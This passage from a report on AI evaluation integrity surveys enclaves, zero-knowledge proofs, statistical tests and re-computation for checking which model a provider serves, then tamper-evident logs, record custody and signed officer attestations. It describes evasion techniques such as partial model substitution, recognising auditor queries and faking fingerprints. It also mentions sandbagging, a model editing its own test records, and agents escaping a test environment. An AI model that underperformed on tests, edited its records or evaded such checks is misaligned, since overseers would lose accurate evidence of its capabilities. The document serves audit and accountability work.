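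Zero-knowledge proofs are attractive because nobody has to trust a chip maker or the owner of the building where the model runs. South and colleagues applied them to model testing in their 2024 paper, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs*. A developer could prove that its model produced each answer in a test, and then prove the score, without revealing the model. Later it could prove that an answer to a customer came from weights with the same cryptographic commitment as the tested model.

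The proofs take far too long. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves. Karvonen and colleagues cite published figures of 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. For Llama 2 13B, the largest model for which they give a proving time, they cite 986 seconds to prepare the commitment and another 803 seconds to prove a single pass.

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from such numbers that proofs for a 2,000-token answer would take weeks. That may be too pessimistic, because it assumes a separate proof for every token, and a developer could perhaps prove a finished answer in one pass. Even then, 15 minutes of computing per answer would rule out routine use. Little had changed by 2026. Jin and colleagues put the overhead of leading systems at thousands of times the computation needed to run the model normally, and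 Bicakci calls proofs for models with tens of billions of weights computationally prohibitive.

Faster computers won't fix another problem, which is that the proof covers exact arithmetic, whereas graphics processors round their results slightly differently from one run to the next. According to Ong and colleagues, a developer also has to translate the model into a form the proof system can handle, which lowers its quality and prevents the use of fast serving software. The model in the proof would therefore differ a little from the one customers normally use, so the proof would not establish that customers are using the tested model.

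### Statistical tests through the public interface

An outsider can check the served model without the developer's cooperation by asking it questions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced a well-known method for this, *Model Equality Testing*, in 2024. The tester sends the same prompts to the public service and to a trusted copy of the model, and calculates how different the two sets of answers are. The tester then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

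With about ten answers per prompt, the method typically caught various changes to the model about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). Gao and colleagues also tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the original weights. A provider can cause such differences without intending fraud, by lowering the numerical precision or adjusting a setting, and some presumably thought that was a normal part of running a service.

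Cai and colleagues then examined how a dishonest provider might avoid detection. The simplest way is to use a substitute model for only some requests. When a provider answered 20% of requests with a lower-precision version of the model, the statistical test flagged it about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest provider. Other methods were no better at detecting lower precision. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style was right about half the time, which is no better than chance, although earlier work had reached about 98% on models from different families. Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, because the system prompt can instruct it to give a different one.

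Some services report the probability the model gave to each token, and Cai and colleagues found these probabilities much more useful than the text for identifying the model being served. But providers can withhold them, and Anthropic's interface did not offer them in March 2025.

#### A newer test

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that honest providers also differ from one another. They use different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. These choices tend to shift all of a service's answers slightly, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers that look very unusual for the advertised model.

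The method runs each answer through a trusted copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising its tokens are. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The answer's score is then

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

If the model's own answers would have an average total surprise of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, an answer with a total of 135 gets a z of 3.5. The tester adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch's scores balance around zero, which accounts for most of the harmless variation. Then the tester counts the answers that still score above 3. In the main experiments, a service failed if this count exceeded a limit of five to eight out of 200 answers, depending on the model and answer length.

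Mei and colleagues tested 26 apparently honest services for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and the false-alarm rate was below 7% for each service. When they replaced a tenth of the answers with another model's, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit of 200 questions cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Under the same conditions, *Model Equality Testing* and another older method caught no substitutions, but both had been adapted to tolerate a wider range of honest services than they were designed for.

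The test's failures are more relevant to the auditor in the example. The test had the most trouble detecting Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model. With short answers, it caught a 10% substitution only 33% or 42% of the time, depending on who served the old model. With long answers, it caught one provider's version 69% of the time but almost never caught the version served on the developer's own platform, even when a quarter of the answers came from it. Checkpoints A and B are probably more alike than two public releases, so a test like this might well fail to distinguish them.

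The test can detect a changed system prompt. One provider openly adds its own, and the test flagged that service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. But it flags an added prompt and a substitute model in the same way, so the auditor would still have to find out which it was.

The biggest limitation of Mei and colleagues' method is that it requires the model's weights. Outsiders can use it to detect dishonest resellers of open models, but not to check whether OpenAI or Anthropic is serving the model described in its safety report. A regulator or auditor could check this if the developer provided a protected copy of the weights.

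### Re-computing logged answers

An auditor with access to the weights can check more directly whether the model would have produced a logged answer. A complete re-run may give a different answer, so newer methods feed the logged answer back into the model and examine the calculation at each token. This is also faster, because the computer can process all the tokens together instead of generating them one by one.

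#### TOPLOC

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers that pass through a stack of layers. TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues' method, records the 128 largest numbers from the last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. A checker then runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the numbers, ignoring small rounding differences.

In the experiments, honest re-runs on different chips and software disagreed on at most 28 of the 128 numbers, while a different model disagreed on at least 125. Adding a short system prompt that told the model to praise tacos caused at least 67 disagreements. With the limit set at 38 disagreements, the method made no mistakes in these tests. It added 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. For the 1,000 hacking transcripts, at 100,000 tokens each, the fingerprints would take up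 about 800 MB.

TOPLOC has already been used in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the training of a reasoning model on computers belonging to many parties, whom the organisers didn't have to trust. The computers wrote answers for the model to learn from, and the organisers checked the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the computers had written the answers. Contributors didn't know which answers the organisers would check, and they lost their reward if a check failed.

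Ong and colleagues report that the method has trouble distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit calculations and that slight further training of the model is harder to detect. A cheat can also write the answer with one model and then run the text once through the approved model to get a genuine fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues explain that the fingerprint proves the approved model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

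That trick reduces the profit for a reseller trying to save money, because the reseller still has to run the expensive model. But a developer that wanted to hide a more dangerous model from a regulator might willingly pay the extra cost. Much of the research on model substitution assumes that the cheater wants to save money, so its arguments about incentives only partly apply to safety audits.

#### DiFR

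The DiFR method closes this gap by checking which tokens the model picks. When a model picks a token at random, the choice depends on a starting number called a seed. If the provider and the checker use the same weights, settings and seed, they should nearly always pick the same token. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% matched. For the tokens that don't match, the checker measures how far they are from the ones it would have picked.

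With a few hundred tokens, this method separated a model cut to 4-bit precision from the original almost perfectly. Detecting a smaller change, in which only the model's working memory of the conversation was cut to 8-bit precision, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The provider needs to store only the text and the seed. A companion method compares compressed numbers from inside the model, as TOPLOC does, and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version.

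The results were weaker when the checker had to allow for several kinds of chip. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the test could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common speed-up technique in which a small model drafts text for the large one to approve. The test also requires the provider to disclose how it picks tokens and to let the checker set or see the seed.

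Anyone can avoid the seed problem by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on outside companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. The method is good for finding honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could use the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

#### AFTUNE

AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, combines logging with enclaves. The provider publishes a hash of the weights. For each request, the provider saves the numbers passing between groups of layers and sends the customer hashes of those numbers. The customer can later choose any group, and an enclave on the provider's side recalculates only that group and reports whether the result agrees with the saved record. The enclave needs to hold only a few layers at a time, and the customer never sees the weights.

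On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, the recording slowed answers by 4% to 15% and took up roughly 1 to 4 MB per request. A check took between 6 and 27 seconds. At 1 MB per request, a product with 100 million requests a day would fill 100 TB daily, so its provider would probably have to delete most of the records within weeks.

The system handles ordinary 16-bit numbers poorly. Rounding errors in one common format can be as large as the changes a cheat would need to alter an answer, so any error limit strict enough to catch the cheat would also accuse honest providers. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend 32-bit precision, but that would double the memory needed for 16-bit weights, which may well cost the provider more than the logging does.

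AFTUNE can also check fine-tuning, so it is the only one of these methods that could help prove that the developer made B from A. The provider saves hashes during training, and an enclave later repeats a random sample of the steps. If a provider skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the record would reveal this about 87% of the time. Small changes are much harder to find. If someone altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half the record would reveal it only 50% to 75% of the time.

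The recording slowed fine-tuning of the two language models by 11% to 36% and produced 131 to 304 GB of data for 2,048 training examples. Three weeks of training at a large developer would involve far more examples, and nobody could keep a complete record of that kind for long.

### Providers that recognise the auditor

Any check that starts with a question is vulnerable to a provider that recognises test questions. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends those questions to the correct model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Carmakers have done something similar with emissions tests. A famous benchmark question is easy to recognise, as is a burst of 200 unusual requests from a new account.

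The best defence is to make the provider commit itself before it knows what the auditor will check. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and returns a commitment to the model's internal calculations with every answer, which means storing about 1 KB per token. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals who they are and demands a proof only after receiving the answers. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) similarly has the provider commit to a trace of the model's internal features before the checker's query.

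After that, random sampling is quite powerful. Suppose a provider used the wrong model for 10% of its answers, and the auditor could tell for certain whether any one answer was genuine. Checking 44 answers at random would find at least one false answer with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99.

However, the auditor must choose from all the answers the service gave. If the provider supplies the list, it can leave out the false ones.

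A commitment also has to cover the answer the customer reads. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes adding to each answer a short summary that contains hidden evidence of the model's identity, which an auditor can test with secret material prepared in advance. But the summary can be genuine while the answer comes from somewhere else. According to the paper, proving the answer's origin requires something more, such as attestation by the provider's machines.

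### Choosing a method

Re-computation is probably the best choice today for the auditor in the example, who has access to the company's files. The auditor would re-run a random sample of B's logged answers, including some given to ordinary customers, on the weights listed in B's manifest. If the developer kept no seeds or fingerprints, the auditor could still measure how surprising the answers are, though this takes more data and is easier to fool. A regulator planning several years ahead has more reason to ask for enclaves, because they can produce evidence with every answer and don't require the regulator to hold any weights.

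The system prompt and the filters need separate attention. Re-computation covers the prompt, because the checker must input everything the model received, but it doesn't cover a filter that blocked the question before the model saw it. An enclave covers only what the developer loads into it. If the filters run on other machines, the enclave's attestation report will be genuine but won't cover them.

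Little of this protects the users of frontier models yet. Azure's service shows that companies can run language models commercially in enclaves, but the protocol linking an enclave to a safety test is a prototype with an 8-billion-weight model. Researchers have used statistical tests and DiFR on live services, but those services all offered open models. The largest language model in AFTUNE's experiments had 14 billion weights. Some frontier developers may use such checks internally, but none of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offers one to outsiders.

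| Method | Regulator | Auditor with access | Outsider | System prompt and filters | Furthest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclaves | Good fit, since the weights stay with the developer | Good fit; can also inspect the enclave's software | Works if the provider sends signed reports with its answers | Both, if they run in the enclave and the report includes them | Commercial language-model services; safety audits only as a prototype |
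| Zero-knowledge proofs | Too slow for large models | Too slow for large models | Would work well if proofs became cheap | Prompt can be part of the proof; each filter model needs its own | Research, with published proving times for models up to 13 billion weights |
| Statistical tests | Useful for surprise checks, with a protected copy of the weights | Useful when logs are missing | Open models only | A changed prompt can raise an alarm, but the cause is unclear; filters not reliably covered | Researchers' tests of live services for open models |
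| Re-computation | Needs a secure place to run the weights, or an enclave at the developer | Best fit today | Mostly open models | Prompt covered; filters need separate logs and checks | TOPLOC in the INTELLECT-2 training run; DiFR in small trials; AFTUNE as a prototype |

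## Keeping the record intact

Re-running logged answers is useful only if the logs and weights are still the ones the developer saved. By the time the auditor arrives, they have spent two years on the company's own disks. Someone may have restored an old backup, tidied up a file or lowered an inconvenient score, and a text file looks the same afterwards. Nobody can stop a company from editing files it owns, but a few cheap steps on the day of the test will make any later edit visible. (These steps protect a false entry just as well as a true one, so they don't help if someone invented the score at the outset.)

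### Timestamps

The simplest step is a trusted timestamp. The developer calculates the hash of the finished evaluation record and sends it to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The authority never sees the record itself. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) calls this a "proof-of-existence", evidence that the data existed before a particular time. Years later, an auditor can hash the stored record again and compare the result with the timestamped hash.

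A timestamp does not show that a record is the only version. The developer could get genuine timestamps for three versions, with mean scores of 60, 55 and 50, and later produce only the one that suits it. To prevent this, the developer has to put its records into a single sequence and let outsiders see how far the sequence extends.

### A hash chain worked by hand

In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Real chains use a method such as SHA-256, which is too laborious to do on paper, so the table uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the new score and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an arbitrary 100, and its four entries are the first four runs of the hacking test. The last column shows the chain after someone changes run 2's score from 58 to 27. Counting the fifth run, which scored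 55, the change would lower the mean to 53.8 tasks, just under the safety line of 54.

| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 62 | 37 × 100 + 62 = 3,762, so 762 | 762 |
| Run 2 | 58 | 37 × 762 + 58 = 28,252, so 252 | 37 × 762 + 27 = 28,221, so 221 |
| Run 3 | 65 | 37 × 252 + 65 = 9,389, so 389 | 37 × 221 + 65 = 8,242, so 242 |
| Run 4 | 60 | 37 × 389 + 60 = 14,453, so 453 | 37 × 242 + 60 = 9,014, so 014 |

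If the editor changes only the score, anyone who recalculates the hash of run 2 will get 221 but find 252 in the file. Replacing 252 with 221 moves the problem to run 3, whose hash of 389 no longer follows from run 2's, and correcting run 3 moves it to run 4.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tests a small free library that keeps chains of this kind. In 2,000 trials, the software edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an entry, and the check caught every change. Nakrani notes that the design guarantees this result, so the trials mainly show that the code works. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds.

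But if the editor goes on to write in 221, 242 and 014, the chain passes every check with the false score in it. At the speed Nakrani measured, rebuilding a real chain of 1,000 entries would take about a fortieth of a second. Nakrani says the library does not defend against someone who controls the storage and recalculates everything.

To guard against this, somebody outside the company can hold a copy of the latest hash. If the developer sent 453 to a regulator after run 4, a chain ending in 014 cannot be the original. A cheat using the toy rule could adjust another score until the chain ended in 453 again, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256. The copy protects only the entries up to run 4, so the developer could still alter or delete run 5 until it sends the next hash. It should therefore send one after every run.

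### Append-only logs and outside witnesses

A hash in one regulator's inbox is easy to lose, and a dishonest developer could send different hashes to different people. Engineers have already dealt with a similar problem on the web. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. An authority could mistakenly give a thief a certificate in the bank's name. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public, append-only logs of certificates, which let the bank look for any it never requested. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for recording the work of AI agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps and notes that the certificate logs operate at internet scale.

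These logs arrange their hashes in a tree. For a log of four runs, the computer hashes each record, combines the first two hashes into a new hash and the last two into another, and combines those two into a root hash. To prove that run 2 is in the log, the developer supplies the record of run 2, the hash of run 1 and the combined hash of runs 3 and 4. The auditor can calculate the root from these and compare it with the published one. For 1,000 transcripts, the proof needs at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes, so the auditor can verify one transcript without receiving the other 999. A similar proof of at most 11 hashes shows that today's log contains everything in last month's, in the same order.

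Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log could still show different versions to different people. Witnesses can prevent this. A witness is an outside computer that stores the last root hash it saw from a log, checks that the next version of the log only adds entries, and signs the new root hash. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, the signature means that, at a given time, the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen had this root hash, so it also dates the log.

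Suppose the auditor accepts a root hash only if four out of five named witnesses have signed it. To get two conflicting versions accepted, the developer would need eight signatures from five witnesses, so at least three of them would have to sign both.

Witnesses receive the log's name, its number of entries and the root hash, and don't need to see any transcripts. Short entries can be guessed from their hashes. If the log published the hash of "run 2: 58", anyone could hash all 201 possible scores and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry, and keeping that number private, prevents this.

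The signatures may also become less secure over time. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) warns of "harvest-now, forge-later" attacks, in which someone copies signed records today and uses a future quantum computer to forge or disown them. A witnessed log limits the damage, because a forged record would also have to match a root hash that outsiders saved years earlier. The developer can also get new timestamps signed with newer methods before the old ones become unsafe.

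None of the laws described earlier requires a log like this for model tests. The European Union's Code encourages signatories to follow "established protocols and technical standards" when securing their records, but does not name any.

### Who should hold the files

Anyone can hold the hashes, but the transcripts and weights need a more carefully chosen holder, because the holder can lose them, leak them or decide who reads them.

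Leaving all the records with the developer creates no extra copies of dangerous material, and the developer's engineers know how to open and explain the files. But the developer then sets the terms of any investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives an example. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

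*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". That is fair when the developer holds both the log and the only copy of its hashes, but too harsh if outsiders received the hashes when the log was made, because the developer can then no longer rewrite it undetected.

An auditor with its own copy can reread a transcript without asking permission when a new question comes up. However, the developer usually pays the auditor, and a small audit firm may be easier to break into than a large AI company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends agreements that specify how auditors may use and store what they see, with consequences for misuse. The Illinois act instead lets the developer stop its auditor from keeping anything.

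A regulator can demand files by law and will probably outlast most of the companies it supervises. However, it may lack people who can run an old test harness. A central archive of every developer's successful attacks would also be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. It makes more sense to give regulators hashes, settings and lists of runs routinely, and transcripts only when they ask.

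Sealed deposit avoids some of these problems. The developer encrypts the record, gives it to a neutral custodian and publishes only its hash. The custodian can't read the record, and the developer can't change or delete the deposited copy. If the developer alone has the key, it can still refuse to open the deposit or claim to have lost the key. The parties could instead split the key so that any two of the developer, the custodian and the regulator can open the deposit. Someone independent also needs to watch the developer encrypt the record, because no one without the key can tell what an encrypted file contains.

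When several companies are involved, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests that each could publish signed pointers to its private records, along with a few harmless details such as model versions and hashes. An outsider could then check that the records fit together without reading them.

In the example, it would probably be best for the developer to send hashes to a regulator and several witnesses, keep the transcripts itself, and deposit a sealed copy of them elsewhere. The developer would keep the weights of A in its own offline storage, because each extra copy makes theft more likely.

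### Lessons from drug-safety laboratories

American drug regulators have dealt with many of the same questions for decades. Before a company tests a new drug on people, laboratories test its safety, often on animals, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on the laboratories' records. The main rules are in *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978), Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

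Each study must have a named study director, who has overall responsibility for it and must make sure that the raw data reach the archive by the time the study closes. Raw data are the original observations needed to reconstruct and evaluate the final report. The archive has a named keeper, an index and restricted access. A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work and keeps a master schedule of all the laboratory's studies, with the start date and current status of each.

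Most of this applies to AI tests. The transcripts are the raw data, and one person could direct the hacking test and be responsible for its files. The master schedule is especially useful because it could show the auditor that a run had begun and never produced a result, if the developer listed each run there before starting it and put the list in its hash chain.

Title 21, Part 11 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), covers records kept on computers. Companies must use secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time when anyone creates, changes or deletes an entry. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. If an engineer corrects 58 to 57, both numbers stay in the record, along with the time of the correction. Part 11 relies on access controls and on inspectors, who can review and copy the audit trail. It does not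 require hash chains or outside witnesses.

The FDA also has leverage that AI regulators lack. It will not consider a study if the laboratory refuses an inspection, and it can disqualify a laboratory that breaks the rules. A drug company with missing records may therefore be unable to sell its drug. Under the American laws described earlier, AI developers don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so a missing transcript has much less serious consequences for them.

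The drug rules would need to change in other ways too. For studies longer than four weeks, the laboratory must keep a reserve sample from each batch of the drug. The closest equivalent for a model is a copy of the tested weights, but most AI tests take days, so a four-week threshold would exempt them. Part 58 also lets laboratories discard fragile samples once they have deteriorated too far to evaluate. Weights don't deteriorate, but a thief can copy them without anything going missing. Unlike a laboratory animal, a model with access to a command line might be able to edit its own records, so the harness should write its log somewhere the model can't reach.

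If a laboratory closes, its records go to the archives of the study's sponsor, usually the drug company. An AI developer that tests its own model is both laboratory and sponsor, so if it closes, nobody is left to receive the records. This is another reason for a sealed deposit.

The FDA's retention periods are short. A laboratory may discard a study's records two years after the study ends if no one submitted the results to the agency in support of an application. The auditor in the example, who arrives after two years, might find that the records were discarded shortly before.

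### Deletion schedules and legal holds

Every large company deletes files, and it should do so under a written retention schedule that states how long it keeps each kind. In the example, the developer might keep hashes, settings and the list of runs indefinitely, final transcripts for ten years and debugging logs for three. The developer should record each deletion in the append-only log, with the date, the rule that allowed it and the person responsible, so that the auditor can tell a routine deletion from a suspicious gap.

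A legal hold is an internal order to stop deleting material that may be needed for a lawsuit or investigation, and it overrides the retention schedule. Courts can also order a company to preserve files, as one did with OpenAI after *The New York Times* and other publishers sued it over copyright.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted from then on (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The court had first discussed the deletions in January. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) reports that a few days later Wang refused to reconsider or narrow the order. In June, OpenAI argued in an objection filed in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy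 of hundreds of millions of users and ignored their choices to delete chats. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

The two sides later agreed to end the continuing duty from 26 September, and the court approved this in October through the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to keep preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts. Bloomberg Law's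 *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs and put off deciding whether to penalise the company.

The preservation order was about customers' chats, so it probably did little to preserve safety-test records, but it shows how disruptive a broad hold can be. A developer that stores test records apart from customer data, and labels them by checkpoint, can preserve everything about A without keeping millions of private conversations.

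The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can compel a company it is investigating to hand over documents and testify. If the agency questioned a developer's safety claims, tests comparing a model with its safeguards on and off could easily be relevant. Destroying records of those tests to obstruct the investigation would be a crime.

### Dangerous and personal material in the logs

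The transcripts most worth checking can also be the most dangerous to keep. Checkpoint A's archive may contain 300 working attacks, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists model outputs on nuclear technology among the materials that law or custom often protects.

Encryption removes much of this danger. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, encrypts the contents of each entry by default and can disclose entries one at a time. A developer could encrypt each transcript with a separate key and put the hash of the encrypted file into the chain. If a transcript proves too dangerous to keep, the developer can destroy its key, which makes the text unreadable but leaves every link in the chain valid. The auditor would still know that the transcript had existed and when, but not what it contained. The developer should therefore first ask an independent expert to read the transcript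 and sign a note of the result.

Test logs raise fewer privacy problems than customers' chats because most test tasks are invented. But a model with internet access may collect real people's details, some tests reuse real conversations, and the logs may name the engineers who ran the tests. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* acknowledges that stronger evidence means keeping more records for longer, and recommends making only the records that matter to the audit tamper-evident. Developers can also keep personal data out of the permanent log, which needs only hashes, and remove names from transcripts before archiving them. They should remove the names before calculating the hash, or the archived transcript won't match it.

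Courts have accepted similar precautions for far more sensitive material. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs after it had removed identifying details, under a protective order restricting their use. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Wang found that OpenAI had failed to show how the disclosure put users' privacy at risk.

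### Preserving the weights

People can use logs to see what a checkpoint did, but they need its weights to test it again. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes saved copies of unreleased weights among the evidence an internal auditor might need.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, and to preserve the answers and a report with the weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic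 Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, had seen nothing comparable from other AI labs.

Anthropic's reasons for the promise included users' attachment to particular models, research on old models and the possibility that models have interests. Auditing was not one of the reasons, and the promise's terms are not designed for it. If the developer in the example had made the same promise, it would have to keep B. It could delete A, which it never released, unless employees had used A heavily. The promise also gives outsiders no right to test the preserved weights, and it ends if the company ceases to exist.

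*On model weight preservation* describes a model so capable of building biological weapons, attacking computers or improving itself that its developer has to shut it down at once. Keeping its weights might then be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out. The essay concludes that Anthropic should, in that case, break its promise to preserve them.

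For a model that dangerous, the argument is convincing. It is weaker for checkpoint A while B is on sale. B's weights are already on many machines connected to the internet, so one encrypted copy of A on a disconnected disk adds little risk, although a thief might prefer A because it lacks the adapter that makes B refuse dangerous requests. Once the developer retires B and clears it from the servers, the archive becomes the main place to steal either model. The developer should review the risk then. If it decides to delete A, it should first repeat any doubtful tests with an outsider present.

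Preserved weights are useful only with a tokenizer, serving software and a harness that still run on current machines. The developer should archive working copies of all three with the weights, and run a few of the 200 tasks every year to check that everything still works.

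## Signing for the record

Hashes and outside witnesses can show that nobody has altered the list of five runs since the day of the test, but not that the list was complete that day or that nobody trained the model to do badly. For that, the auditor needs a statement from someone in a position to know. An officer attestation is such a statement, written and signed by a senior person who could lose money or their job, or in some cases go to prison, if it is false.

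Much of the benefit comes before anyone signs, because having to sign can prompt checks that might not happen otherwise. Suppose the developer's chief technology officer (CTO) has to state that the five runs were the only ones. A careful CTO will ask the head of testing how anybody could be sure of that, and will want to see the list of jobs that the company's computers ran that week. If the list shows a sixth run, the developer can still add it to the record.

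The attestation also gives the auditor a person to question and a definite claim to check. An unsigned safety report may have a dozen editors, and if a sentence in it turns out to be false, each editor can say someone else wrote it.

### Drafting the statement

The developer first has to choose a signer. The engineer who ran the hacking test knows most about it but can't delay a release, while the chief executive has that power but relies mainly on what other people report. The CTO is a reasonable compromise if that job covers both testing and release.

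The next choice is what to assert. "We ran the test five times" is a factual claim that a single log entry could disprove, whereas "We complied with our safety framework" is partly a legal opinion, which a signer can defend by reading the framework generously. The statement also needs to cover omissions, because a company could truthfully report checkpoint A's score and announce a new product, leaving readers to assume wrongly that the product was A.

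The knowledge standard determines what happens if the signer is wrong. Suppose an engineer deleted a sixth run and told nobody:

- If the CTO stated flatly that there were five runs, the statement is false, however honest the CTO was.
- If the CTO wrote "to my knowledge", the statement is true, and would be true even if the CTO had asked no one.
- If the CTO wrote "after reasonable inquiry", the answer depends on what the CTO did. Checking the job list and questioning the head of testing would probably be enough.

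The third version suits model tests best, because the job list exists and takes little time to check.

Staff can sign supporting statements about the parts they saw. The head of testing would sign for the runs and scores, the person in charge of model storage for the hashes, and the head of safeguards for the filters. Accountants call these sub-certifications. They help an officer find out the facts, but officers can also use them to shift blame to their staff, so the officer should have to question the staff as well as collect their signatures.

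Someone has to be penalized if the signed statement is a lie. A fine on the company falls mostly on its shareholders. A personal penalty falls on the signer, but if it also covers honest mistakes, the signer will ask lawyers to remove every definite claim. The form should let the signer list exceptions, so that a CTO who discovers a problem can still sign a true statement.

A statement for the invented example might read:

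> I am the chief technology officer and had the authority to delay the release of checkpoint B. My company ran its 200-task hacking test five times on checkpoint A, whose root hash appears in the attached manifest. The model solved 62, 58, 65, 60 and 55 tasks. Nobody ran any of the 200 tasks on checkpoint A at any other time, and nobody trained or instructed it to score lower than it could. Checkpoint B is a later model, and the attached record describes how it differs. Our safety rule required extra safeguards, which were working when we released checkpoint B. I have read the test summary and the list of computing jobs, and questioned the heads of testing, model storage and safeguards, whose signed statements I attach. After this inquiry, I believe that this statement is true and omits nothing that would make it misleading. I report one exception: an engineer restarted the practice network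 between runs 2 and 3.

| Phrase | What it commits the CTO to |
|---|---|
| "had the authority to delay the release" | The CTO can't later claim to have been a bystander |
| "whose root hash appears in the attached manifest" | The statement is about one exact set of files |
| "any of the 200 tasks … at any other time" | There were no partial or abandoned runs, including by other teams |
| "nobody trained or instructed it to score lower" | No person weakened the model; it could still have held back by itself |
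| "Checkpoint B is a later model" | Readers can't take A's score for B's |
| "working when we released checkpoint B" | The safeguards were on at that moment, with no promise about later days |
| "have questioned the heads of …" | Three people can confirm or deny that the CTO asked |
| "After this inquiry, I believe" | An honest mistake is excusable, but failing to ask is not |
| "omits nothing that would make it misleading" | The CTO can't hide a bad fact behind true sentences |
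| "Exception" | The CTO knew of the restart and disclosed it |

A CTO could honestly sign the statement even if the 200 tasks were a poor measure of hacking ability, because it doesn't cover the quality of the test. A chip's remote attestation could support the sentence about the root hash, but not the one about other runs.

### The signature in SB 1047

American AI law came closest to requiring such a statement in 2024, with California's SB 1047. The June version would have required an annual certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury, according to the California Legislature's summary. The CTO or a more senior officer would have had to sign it and send it to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division.

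In August, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed both the perjury penalty and the new body. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that "certifications" became "statements of compliance" sent to the attorney general, and that the bill created no new criminal liability. Existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still have applied.

The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* still required the CTO's signature. The statement was due within 30 days of the model's first release and every year while the model remained in use. It had to assess the harm the model could cause and the risk that the developer's safety measures would be insufficient. The signer also had to describe how they had verified compliance, which materials they had reviewed, what testing supported the statement, and how to contact any outsiders they had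 relied on.

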